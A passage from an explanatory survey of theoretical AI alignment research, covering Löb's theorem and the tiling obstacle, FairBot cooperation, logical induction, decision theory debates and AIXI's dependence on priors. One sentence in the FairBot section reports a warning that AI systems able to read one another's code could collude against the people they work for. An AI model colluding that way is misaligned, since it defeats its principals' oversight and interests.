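The four theoretical lines with estimates have between 6 and 33 full-time workers in total. The survey also names at least eight people under agent foundations in the narrow sense, some of whom are also listed elsewhere. The total is therefore probably no more than about 40, or roughly 7% of the approximately 600 people who worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. The field is still much larger than MIRI's old team. At the top of the range, it does as many researcher-years of work in one year as Garrabrant estimated for MIRI in a decade.

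These figures are very rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, had no specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. The survey mostly captures work that is easy to describe, so it probably misses some of Gietelink Oldenziel's pockets. One organisation complained that its entry listed three works with correct links but titles that a language model seemed to have invented.

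Other estimates differ because people disagree about what to count. *PSA*, a post by two AI safety researchers, argues that almost nobody is working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. Their short list includes the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind that work on agent foundations and other topics, and scattered academics and independent researchers. Another researcher replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who try to make current models more honest or easier to supervise.

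Another reply to *PSA* describes theoretical alignment as being in a slump. Five years earlier, many people had assumed that human-level AI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, which might also show how to control it. Developers then made rapid progress with more data and computing power, and it became hard to see where an abstract theory would fit. Someone familiar with the Alignment Research Center's work answered that its researchers do ambitious theory and plan to apply it directly to language models. The slump may therefore mainly affect theories with no clear application to existing systems.

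Daniel Murfet, a mathematician whom MacDermott mentioned as a possible precedent for his recruitment scheme, fits this pattern. He brought singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how models learn, into alignment research. The survey lists 14 works in 2025 on the wider subject of how networks develop during training, and estimates that 10 to 50 people work on it. Here an outsider's specialised mathematics has attracted a sizeable group, partly because people can apply it to existing networks.

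Funders can also reduce variety without meaning to. The researcher who struggled to choose among six frameworks argues that the main funders expand work that is already succeeding and drop work that doesn't scale. People who care about foundations then take jobs in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and plan to return to theory later. This researcher recommends an ordinary part-time job instead, so that people can choose their own questions. Some institutions do fund theory, and Kosoy's small group has had support from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and two British government bodies, the research agency ARIA and the AI Security Institute.

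Researchers in agent foundations publish both papers and forum posts. Wentworth's *The Plan* and Altair's research agenda are posts on LessWrong, while the 2025 work on putting AIXI inside its world appeared in technical papers. A post can attract expert criticism within hours, as Altair's did, but no referee has to check its proofs. Posts also do little for an academic's career. MacDermott knew of no introduction to the subject that looked respectable enough for an academic to cite when justifying a research project. The ILIAD conferences, held in Berkeley in 2024 and 2025, try to connect forum and academic research by bringing mathematicians and alignment researchers together and publishing proceedings.

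### Whether AI tools speed up the theory

In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion from March 2026, a colleague of David Lorell (apparently Wentworth) said that Lorell tried to hand some of their research work to a language model at least once a day. The colleague said the models were best at finding known facts relevant to a problem, and could occasionally combine a few into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. They were almost always useless for anything new, because they put together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

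Some of this is already out of date. Later in the same discussion, the colleague said AI had begun to speed up their programming dramatically, though it still had mediocre taste. Someone testing newer models said they were clearly better at what earlier ones already did fairly well, but that it was too early to say whether they could help with new theory. AI systems have continued to improve quickly at mathematics, and people are using them for more than searching. In October 2026, LessWrong.ru's *Сборщик RSS-лент*, a feed of LessWrong posts, carried a post on conflicts between a person's present and future selves. Its author, whose mentor was Ngo, had developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI.

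Better proofs would not remove the main difficulty if researchers are stuck on definitions. Suppose someone defines an agent as anything whose behaviour maximises some utility function. An AI system could quickly prove that a bottle cap is an agent by choosing a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to everything else. Proof-checking software could confirm every step, but the definition would still be useless for telling agents from other objects.

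Wentworth has explained why this part of the work is hard to hand to AI. If a model proposes an important concept that a paper supposedly lacks, he can usually check whether the proposal is right, but he has no way to check a model's claim that nothing is missing. A model trained to produce ideas that people can verify might therefore routinely overlook important concepts without anyone noticing. The researcher with the six frameworks, who believes their own intellectual output has roughly tripled because of language models, reports a similar weakness. More capable models seemed better at reasoning within a given way of looking at a problem but worse at switching to another.

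How much AI could speed up the field depends on how researchers divide their time. If they spend 40% of it on proofs and 60% on choosing definitions, AI that writes every proof instantly makes the research only about 1.7 times as fast. But faster proofs could also help with choosing definitions, because a failed proof can show how to improve a definition, as it did with Euler's formula. If testing a definition takes an afternoon instead of three months, a theorist can try many more of them, including ones that look unpromising. The theorist still has to decide which counterexamples matter, though AI could shorten that step too if it becomes good at finding cases like the hollow cube.

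## Self-reference, logical uncertainty and decision theory

Much of MIRI's work on self-reference, logical uncertainty and decision theory consists of theorems, so it is a good place to check whether later results use earlier ones. One line of research began with the question of how an AI system could trust a successor.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own logic

Suppose an AI system takes an action only if it can prove the action safe. Its programmers offer to replace it with a faster system that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. The original can't check all of the successor's future actions, because the successor will think of actions that the original has not. The original needs a general argument that the successor will act only on proofs, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe.

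The claim that whatever the successor proves is true causes the trouble. Let T be the logical theory that both systems use, and let □P mean "T proves P". The original has to prove □P → P, where P says that some action is safe. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about when this is possible, which holds for any theory that includes basic arithmetic:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

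T can therefore prove □P → P, the claim that P is true if T proves it, only if T already proves P. If P is "1 = 2", then □P → P amounts to the claim that T never proves 1 = 2. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the result that a consistent T cannot prove this claim.

The obstacle to trust follows in four steps:

1. The original approves the successor only if T proves that everything the successor does will be safe.
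2. The successor may take any action that T proves safe. So T must prove, for every possible action b, that if T proves b safe, then b is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every possible action is safe.
4. Some possible actions are not safe, so T has proved something false.

A system with a reliable logic therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor with the same logic, even an exact copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls it the Löbian obstacle. An agent design "tiles" if its agents approve successors of the same design, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

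One workaround is to give each successor a weaker logic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, but the chain ends after a hundred generations. Benya Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" replaces the number with a symbol with no specified value. Every generation can then use the same axioms, although each trusts only a theory one step weaker than its own.

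James Payor's May 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* avoids the obstacle in a toy problem. Someone asks a program whether it wants chocolate and whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. The aim is for every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate. The natural approach is to call a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors, and to have it accept Y when T proves that Y is good. Such a program cannot prove itself good, because it would have to show that □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y, including one that refuses chocolate.

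Payor changes the definition. A program is now good* if it takes the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good*. His program accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good*. For this program to be good*, it must take the chocolate, which it does, and the following must hold for every Y:

□good*(Y) → □good*(Y)

This is trivially true, so the program can prove itself good* and accept its own copy.

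The program proves less than its designers wanted. It can prove that every future successor will come with a proof, but not that the proofs will be right. A person who trusts T can conclude that every program in the chain takes the chocolate, but the program can't. It also rejects some harmless successors, such as one that accepts Y after proving only that a proof about Y exists. Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone proposed the idea 13 years earlier. One reader worried that the circular definition might have many solutions, so that programs using different ones would distrust each other, but then realised that Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

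### Using Löb's theorem to cooperate

Löb's theorem can also help agents reach a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. To see why, let P be the statement that both cooperate. If T proves P, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both do. This argument can be carried out inside T, so T proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem T proves P. A FairBot still defects against a program that always defects.

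Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length. In a 2019 paper in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches and used it to show that limited FairBots can cooperate too. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, researchers have explored almost none of the possible designs for programs of this kind. The survey also warns that AI systems able to read one another's code could collude against the people they work for.

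Abram Demski, in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), points out that this cooperation is fragile. It can fail if the two programs use slightly different theories, even when each is confident that both theories are reliable. He sees more promise in a relative of Löb's theorem that Payor discovered:

If T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P.

The proof is short. If P is true, then so is □P → P, so T proves P → (□P → P). A standard rule of provability turns this into □P → □(□P → P), which together with the assumption gives □P → P. Since T proves □P → P, it also proves □(□P → P), and the assumption then gives P.

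Demski thinks this lemma will be easier to extend to agents that use probabilities. AI Alignment Forum's *Payor's Lemma* (2023) lists a post whose title claims that the lemma holds in one form of probabilistic logic. However, Demski did not yet know how to turn the lemma into a general method for making decisions. Critch's example strategy needs a definition of "cooperate" in advance, which most decision problems do not supply.

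### Putting a price on unproved statements

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A person can think that their opinion of a conjecture is probably accurate without thinking that the conjecture is probably true. Ordinary probability theory can't describe such a person. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. Under the rules of probability, a claim is at least as likely as anything that implies it, so an ideal Bayesian would have to be certain of the digit without calculating it.

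The solution in "Logical Induction" resembles a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. A slow program publishes theorems one after another. The traders are also programs, and each one's computing time on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

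Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares before anyone knows which statements are true by considering every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net gain, across all days and all such assignments, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no trader of this kind exploits.

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people should obey the laws of probability because otherwise a bookmaker could sell them bets that lose whatever happens. A bookmaker who knows more mathematics than a customer can always sell the customer such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken this standard of rationality, requiring protection only against bookmakers who can find their bets efficiently.

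Suppose that on day n the market prices the statement that digit number 10ⁿ of pi is a 7. No known method would let a trader calculate such a distant digit in the time available. If the market keeps charging only 5 cents, a trader can start with $1, spend 1% of its money on these shares, wait for the answer and repeat. Its money grows by 19% when the digit is a 7 and shrinks by 1% when it is not. If 100 out of 1,000 digits are sevens, it ends with

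1.19¹⁰⁰ × 0.99⁹⁰⁰ ≈ $4,200.

The trader can never lose more than its first dollar, but its possible gains are unlimited, so this market is not a logical inductor. If the price were 20 cents, another trader could profit by selling. The price of each new statement therefore has to approach 10 cents. Once the slow program has computed a digit, the price of the statement about it moves to $1 or $0. The example assumes that sevens make up a tenth of these digits and that no efficient method predicts them, which nobody has proved.

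Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that sets the prices. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into a single firm, with limits on their losses. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever undecided statements turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders' orders must change continuously with prices.

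The requirement of gradual change also prevents a paradox. One example involves a statement that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A share in it is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader who could switch suddenly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would always win. Traders whose orders change gradually can't do this, and over time the prices of such statements approach 50 cents.

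Garrabrant and colleagues show that this one criterion implies many properties that others had proposed separately as marks of good reasoning. A logical inductor's probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. If a program only produces outputs in a certain range, a logical inductor learns this well before it could check each output. It also learns which probabilities it currently assigns, and it comes to trust its future probabilities. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of 0.8, its current probability moves to roughly 0.8. This is a probabilistic form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for agents that rely on proofs.

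Logical induction is the strongest result in this line of research, but its inventors call it impractical. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes. Someone could replace the market's prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor. For the same reason, no finite set of answers from a language model could show that the model violates the logical induction criterion. Testing existing AI systems against the criterion, as some have suggested, would first require a version that bounds how quickly errors must disappear.

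Others have adapted the method. Vanessa Kosoy's 2017 work on forecasting with incomplete models uses a similar competition among gamblers, and was a step towards infra-Bayesianism. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published a theory of bounded rationality that applies the idea to decisions, which the original algorithm does not make. In their theory, hypotheses compete to recommend actions. Each hypothesis predicts the reward for following its recommendation, and the agent stops relying on those that predict too much.

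### Newcomb's problem and its descendants

MIRI's decision theory has a separate origin in philosophy. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the player would take both. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time.

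Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice can cause. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both, which is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability that the opaque box holds the million. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that people who take both boxes usually end up poorer, but he thought this was because the predictor rewards irrational people.

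Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor forecasts the decision by computing the same function, the output affects both the prediction and the choice, so the agent should take one box. Functional decision theory can disagree with evidential decision theory. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Choosing to smoke may be evidence of having the gene, but no output of the agent's function changes its genes, so functional decision theory permits smoking.

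Functional decision theory also differs from causal and evidential decision theory in a case due to the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is good at reading people finds a traveller stranded in a desert, and will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive. If she follows causal or evidential decision theory, she will have no reason to pay once in town, so the driver leaves her behind. If she follows functional decision theory, she will pay, so he gives her the lift.

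The idea predates 2017. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in 2009 in response to Yudkowsky's early writing on timeless decision theory. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have given up the $10 on heads. An agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

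Dai's original rule chooses one action at a time. For an observation o and an action a, it maximises

E[U | I respond to o with a]

using the probabilities the agent had before it saw o. Dai noticed that this can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Someone asks it to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again. It receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and otherwise nothing. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that it presses red the other time. Pressing red is then worth $4.50 and pressing green only $1. In 2010 Dai corrected the rule by making the agent choose a whole policy π at once:

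E[U | I follow π]

The policy of always pressing green is worth $10, so the agent chooses it. The later rule corrects a known fault in the earlier one, which is clear progress, though it rests on an example rather than a theorem.

### What if the algorithm had given another answer?

All these rules compare what the agent does with what it might have done, but for a deterministic program, the alternatives are logically impossible. If a program takes one box, then "the program takes both boxes" is as false as 1 = 2, and in ordinary logic everything follows from such a falsehood. Researchers call comparisons with these impossible alternatives logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has a diagram of which facts depend on its function, but they have no general method for drawing it.

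Löb's theorem makes the difficulty precise in Demski and Garrabrant's example of a program that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose it takes the $10 unless it can prove P:

P: "If I take the $5, I get $5. If I take the $10, I get nothing."

If T proves P, the program takes the $5 and receives $5. The second half of P is then also true, because its "if" clause is false. So T proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The program therefore takes the $5 because it has correctly proved P, even though P is useless as a guide to choice.

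One partial repair is to have the program take any action as soon as it proves that it will not take that action. A reliable theory then contains no such proofs, so the program can't prove that an action is worthless by first proving that it won't take it. This works in simple problems but doesn't specify the right counterfactuals in general.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) cites a harder case, "agent simulates predictor", from a LessWrong post. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has enough computing power to reproduce all of the predictor's reasoning. It works out whether the million is in the box and then takes both boxes, since its choice no longer seems to affect what is in the box. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent that took one box because it could not do the calculation would have got $1,000,000. To avoid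 being worse off for thinking more, an agent would have to ignore some mathematical facts it has worked out.

### What philosophers object to

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal that rejected it, published his objections in 2018. In one example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it tells him to have them. Schwarz finds this absurd because the man already exists, and having children would only make his life worse.

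In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill gave an example with higher stakes. A person must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free but contains a bomb if the predictor expected the person to take the right-hand one. The predictor makes one mistake in 10²⁴ predictions, and it has left a note telling the person that the bomb is in the left-hand box. Functional decision theory still recommends taking the left-hand box, even though the bomb will kill the person.

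Defenders reply that people who would take the left-hand box almost never find a bomb there. Their policy saves $100 nearly every time and kills them once in 10²⁴ cases, so it is better on average unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill argues that the person is not choosing a policy in advance and can see that this is the unlucky case. The two sides disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should judge single acts or whole policies, and the defenders' arithmetic doesn't settle that. An AI designer, who does choose a policy in advance, has more reason to judge whole policies than the person in front of the bomb does.

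MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. Whether it gives different answers or the same answers in a different notation depends on how its users read the sign. If one calculator is predicting the other, functional decision theory gives different advice in the two cases. A defender could say that the agent only needs beliefs about what depends on its decision, not an objective fact. But this raises the problem of logical counterfactuals again, because nobody has said which of those beliefs are reasonable. Ben Levinstein and Soares defended the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, so the debate has reached academic philosophy, but their defence did not say which beliefs are reasonable either.

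### Bringing trust and decisions together

*Understanding Trust* connects work on tiling with work on decision theory. A causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would, if it could, modify itself before the predictor examined it so that it would take only one box, so causal decision theory does not tile. Updateless agents already do what they would have committed themselves to, so they should have less reason to change. Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem to this effect and sketched several.

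Their simplest theorem concerns Dai's corrected rule. They assume a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without rewriting. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof is valid but offers little insight into trust, because the agent chooses all its future actions in one calculation and never has to rely on a later self.

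Demski and colleagues therefore return to Dai's original rule, under which the agent doesn't know exactly what it will choose later. They prove that the agent has no reason to rewrite itself if several conditions hold. One is that a rewrite can change the agent's response to only one observation. A stronger condition is that the agent values "whatever I choose later" at least as highly as the best particular choice it can identify now. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good her next move will be before she has found it.

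For example, an agent might value one later action at 8 and another at 6, but value its future choice between them at only 7.5 because it expects to make mistakes. It would gain 0.5 by forcing itself to take the better action. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the strong condition with one that allows this kind of error. The error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so an agent that undervalues its future choice by at most 0.5 can gain at most 0.5 from rewriting itself. The incentive to rewrite itself would disappear only if learning reduced the error to zero for every available rewrite.

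Demski and colleagues explain why logical induction cannot yet supply an updateless agent's beliefs. An updateless agent relies on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. In a variant of Omega's game, the agent first sees some practice tosses of a biased coin. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11, because the expected gain from tails then exceeds the expected loss from heads. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses new mathematical knowledge the way this agent uses the practice tosses, whenever doing so helps it, but they do not know how to define one.

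Sam Eisenstat has addressed a different problem, which is that a logical inductor has not yet assigned probabilities to statements long enough to describe its beliefs in full. His "Bayesian logical induction" adds rules for these longer statements. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto also built a version of updateless decision theory on logical induction, but Demski and colleagues say it was not very good and led to no tiling theorem. They conjecture that further consistency rules will produce such a theorem.

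### Which results depend on earlier ones

The proofs and definitions show more continuity within each topic than between topics.

| Earlier work | Later work | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Löb's theorem | Obstacle to self-trust; cooperation between FairBots; the $5 and $10 problem | The later proofs use the theorem |
| Löb's theorem | Critch's theorem for limited proof searches | The later theorem adapts the earlier one |
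| Ramsey's and de Finetti's betting arguments | Logical induction | The later criterion weakens the earlier one |
| Dai's updateless rules | Tiling theorems in *Understanding Trust* | The later theorems are about the earlier rules |
| Löb's theorem | Logical induction | Both concern self-trust, but the later proofs do not need the theorem |
| Logical induction | Updateless decision theory | Researchers hope to combine them and have only partial results |
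| Timeless and updateless decision theory | Functional decision theory | The later theory develops their ideas by argument and example |

Researchers in this line of work also share negative results. The Löbian obstacle showed them which kind of self-trust to stop looking for, and it still shapes Payor's and Demski's work more than a decade later. Another negative result helped lead to logical induction. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and others proposed an ideal assignment of probabilities to logical statements, and Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program could even approximate it. Garrabrant and colleagues then made computability their first requirement for logical induction.

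Use by outsiders is harder to measure. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented a short version of logical induction to academics who study rationality and knowledge, and Conitzer, an established computer scientist, has built on it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites Critch's theorem, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), which concerns an idealised device for agents that reason about one another, cites logical induction. A citation is weaker evidence of use than a proof that depends on the earlier theorem.

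This line of research has produced no tool that engineers use and no confirmed prediction about an existing AI system. Its best result outside alignment is in game theory, where FairBot shows how programs that read each other's code can cooperate without being identical. Even in this area, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell have collected match-ups between simple programs for which researchers can guess the outcome but have not proved it.

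## Universal agents and learning theory

Most of MIRI's work on trust and decisions began with logic, but another group of theorists started from learning. They asked how well an agent could do if, at the start, it knew only that some program could simulate its world. Their standard answer is Marcus Hutter's AIXI.

### How AIXI chooses an action

An agent that knew the true probability of every event could use the expected utility formula to choose its actions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter treats the unknown probabilities as the main remaining problem. He replaces them with a generalised version of the prior (a set of starting probabilities) that Ray Solomonoff devised for prediction in the 1960s.

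In Solomonoff's prior, each hypothesis is a program for a fixed universal machine, which can run any program. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The learner discards every program whose output disagrees with what it observes, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

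At step k, AIXI takes this action:

aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ_eₖ … max over aₘ of Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_p 2^−ℓ(p)

Here m is the last step of the agent's life, aᵢ is its action at step i, and eᵢ is what it then perceives, which includes a reward rᵢ. The last sum covers every program p that outputs exactly the perceptions e₁ to eₘ when U runs it on the actions a₁ to aₘ, and ℓ(p) is the program's length. The bracket adds up the rewards from now on. The alternating sums and maxima mean that AIXI averages over what it might perceive and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. "Argmax" picks the current action that gives the highest result.

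AIXI's formula already accounts for the value of finding things out. Suppose two programs, one 8 bits long and the other 10, fit everything AIXI has seen. Under both, waiting gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Pulling a certain lever gives nothing under the 8-bit program and 1 every time under the 10-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight, so its probability is 0.8. With one step left, AIXI waits, because the lever's expected reward is only 0.2. With five steps left, it tries the lever. If the lever gives a reward, AIXI keeps pulling it and gets 5 in total. If not, AIXI goes back to waiting and gets 2. The expected total is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, compared with 2.5 for waiting throughout.

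In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. For a policy π, it is

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) × V(π, ν)

where ν ranges over the environments that programs can simulate, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν on the machine U, and V(π, ν) is the reward that the policy can expect in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy scores well if it earns a lot in many environments, and simple environments count most. AIXI has the highest possible score because this sum is what it maximises. The measure has an odd feature, though. If later rewards count for less, a big enough table of AIXI's responses to everything that could happen in its early steps scores almost as high as AIXI.

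*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) called AIXI a mathematical "solution" to the problem of AI. It described AIXI as essentially uniquely defined and Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

### What a bad prior does

The weights depend on the machine U, because a program that is short for one machine may be long for another. This hardly matters for pure prediction. A translator exists between any two universal machines, so changing the machine changes both the length of the shortest program and the limit on the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

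The lever example shows why. Suppose that under the 8-bit program, pulling the lever permanently ends all reward. With n steps left, pulling it is worth 0.2n and waiting is worth 0.5n, so AIXI never pulls it, whatever the value of n. AIXI also learns nothing about the lever by waiting, because both programs predict the same results for an agent that waits. A pure predictor can't get stuck this way, because it sees what happened regardless of what it guessed.

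Leike and Hutter call the general version a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π and any small number ε, they construct a prior that gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives no further reward once it deviates. As long as the agent follows π, it keeps assigning this world a probability of 1/(1 + ε). Its expected reward from deviating is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so AIXI follows π for as long as it expects a reward of more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, this means AIXI follows π whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward. In a task that rewards predicting bits, such as coin tosses, it might keep following a policy that gets only a third of them right.

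Another bad prior makes AIXI indifferent between actions. The machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's choices with a random key, so every action has the same expected reward over a limited lifetime.

The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness. An agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it, and AIXI built for one machine can score almost zero under another. Pareto optimality is no better, because every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival that behaves differently, there is a situation in which their actions first differ. Some simple environment leads to that situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the policy does and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good in every environment.

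Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, which weakens one possible defense of AIXI, that nobody would choose a machine this strange. One candidate definition requires that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a reference machine. This would not exclude the dogmatic machine, which for ε = 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. It also leaves open which reference machine to choose, which is the original question again.

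Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that asymptotic optimality was the only non-trivial standard left that did not depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. An agent meets this standard if its performance eventually approaches the best possible in its true environment, at least on average over time. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI does not meet it, and Tor Lattimore had described an agent that does because it explores more. Leike and Hutter doubted that asymptotic optimality was the right goal. Lattimore's agent must take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. An agent that falls into a trap no policy can escape also counts as optimal, because nothing it could do from there would be better.

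### Agents that have to predict one another

Because no program can simulate AIXI, AIXI's hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Game theorists had already studied a version of this problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a game forever, each choosing the best response to its own beliefs. They proved that if each player gives some positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition known as a "grain of truth", play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

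The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose beliefs cover the whole set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about such opponents is another strategy of this kind. But adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, makes the best responses fall outside the set. Only toy examples like this one were known, and several economists had proved that no set could have certain attractive combinations of properties. Hutter put the problem on a list of open questions in 2009.

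The tool that solved it came largely from MIRI. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced it in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Like the oracles in complexity theory, a reflective oracle answers questions instantly, but its questions are about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability above a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The oracle has similar freedom when the program might never finish.

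This freedom prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above one half, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always answer no and q would be zero. If q were below one half, the oracle would always answer yes and q would be one. Only q = 1/2 is consistent. In logical induction, the price of a paradoxical statement settles near 50 cents for a similar reason.

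Leike and colleagues considered every environment that a program with access to a reflective oracle can simulate. A Bayesian agent's weighted average of these environments is also one of them, and the agent can find its best action using only the oracle. Suppose action α is worth 0.7 and action β is worth 0.5. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. It is, so the agent takes α. In a tie the oracle may give either answer, and either one leads to a best action. Since a program with the oracle can simulate such an agent, the agent's hypotheses can include worlds containing other agents as powerful as itself.

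They also proved that an ordinary program can approximate such an oracle arbitrarily closely. The program assigns rough answers to the first few questions, then refines them and adds more questions, going back whenever the answers become inconsistent. The answers converge, but an observer can't tell how close they are at any given time.

The 2015 negative result shaped the rest of the paper. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match while the second wins if they don't. Leike and colleagues gave both players dogmatic priors and did not tell them what game they were playing. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever. The second could win every time by learning this pattern, but it always shows heads because it believes that any change would be disastrous, so it wins only a third of the time. A grain of truth therefore isn't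 enough when the players don't know the game.

Leike and colleagues therefore aimed for asymptotic optimality and used Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with the probability it currently assigns to each, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to escape a dogmatic prior. In any game that a program can simulate, if every agent does this, the probability that a given agent's strategy is close to the best response approaches 1.

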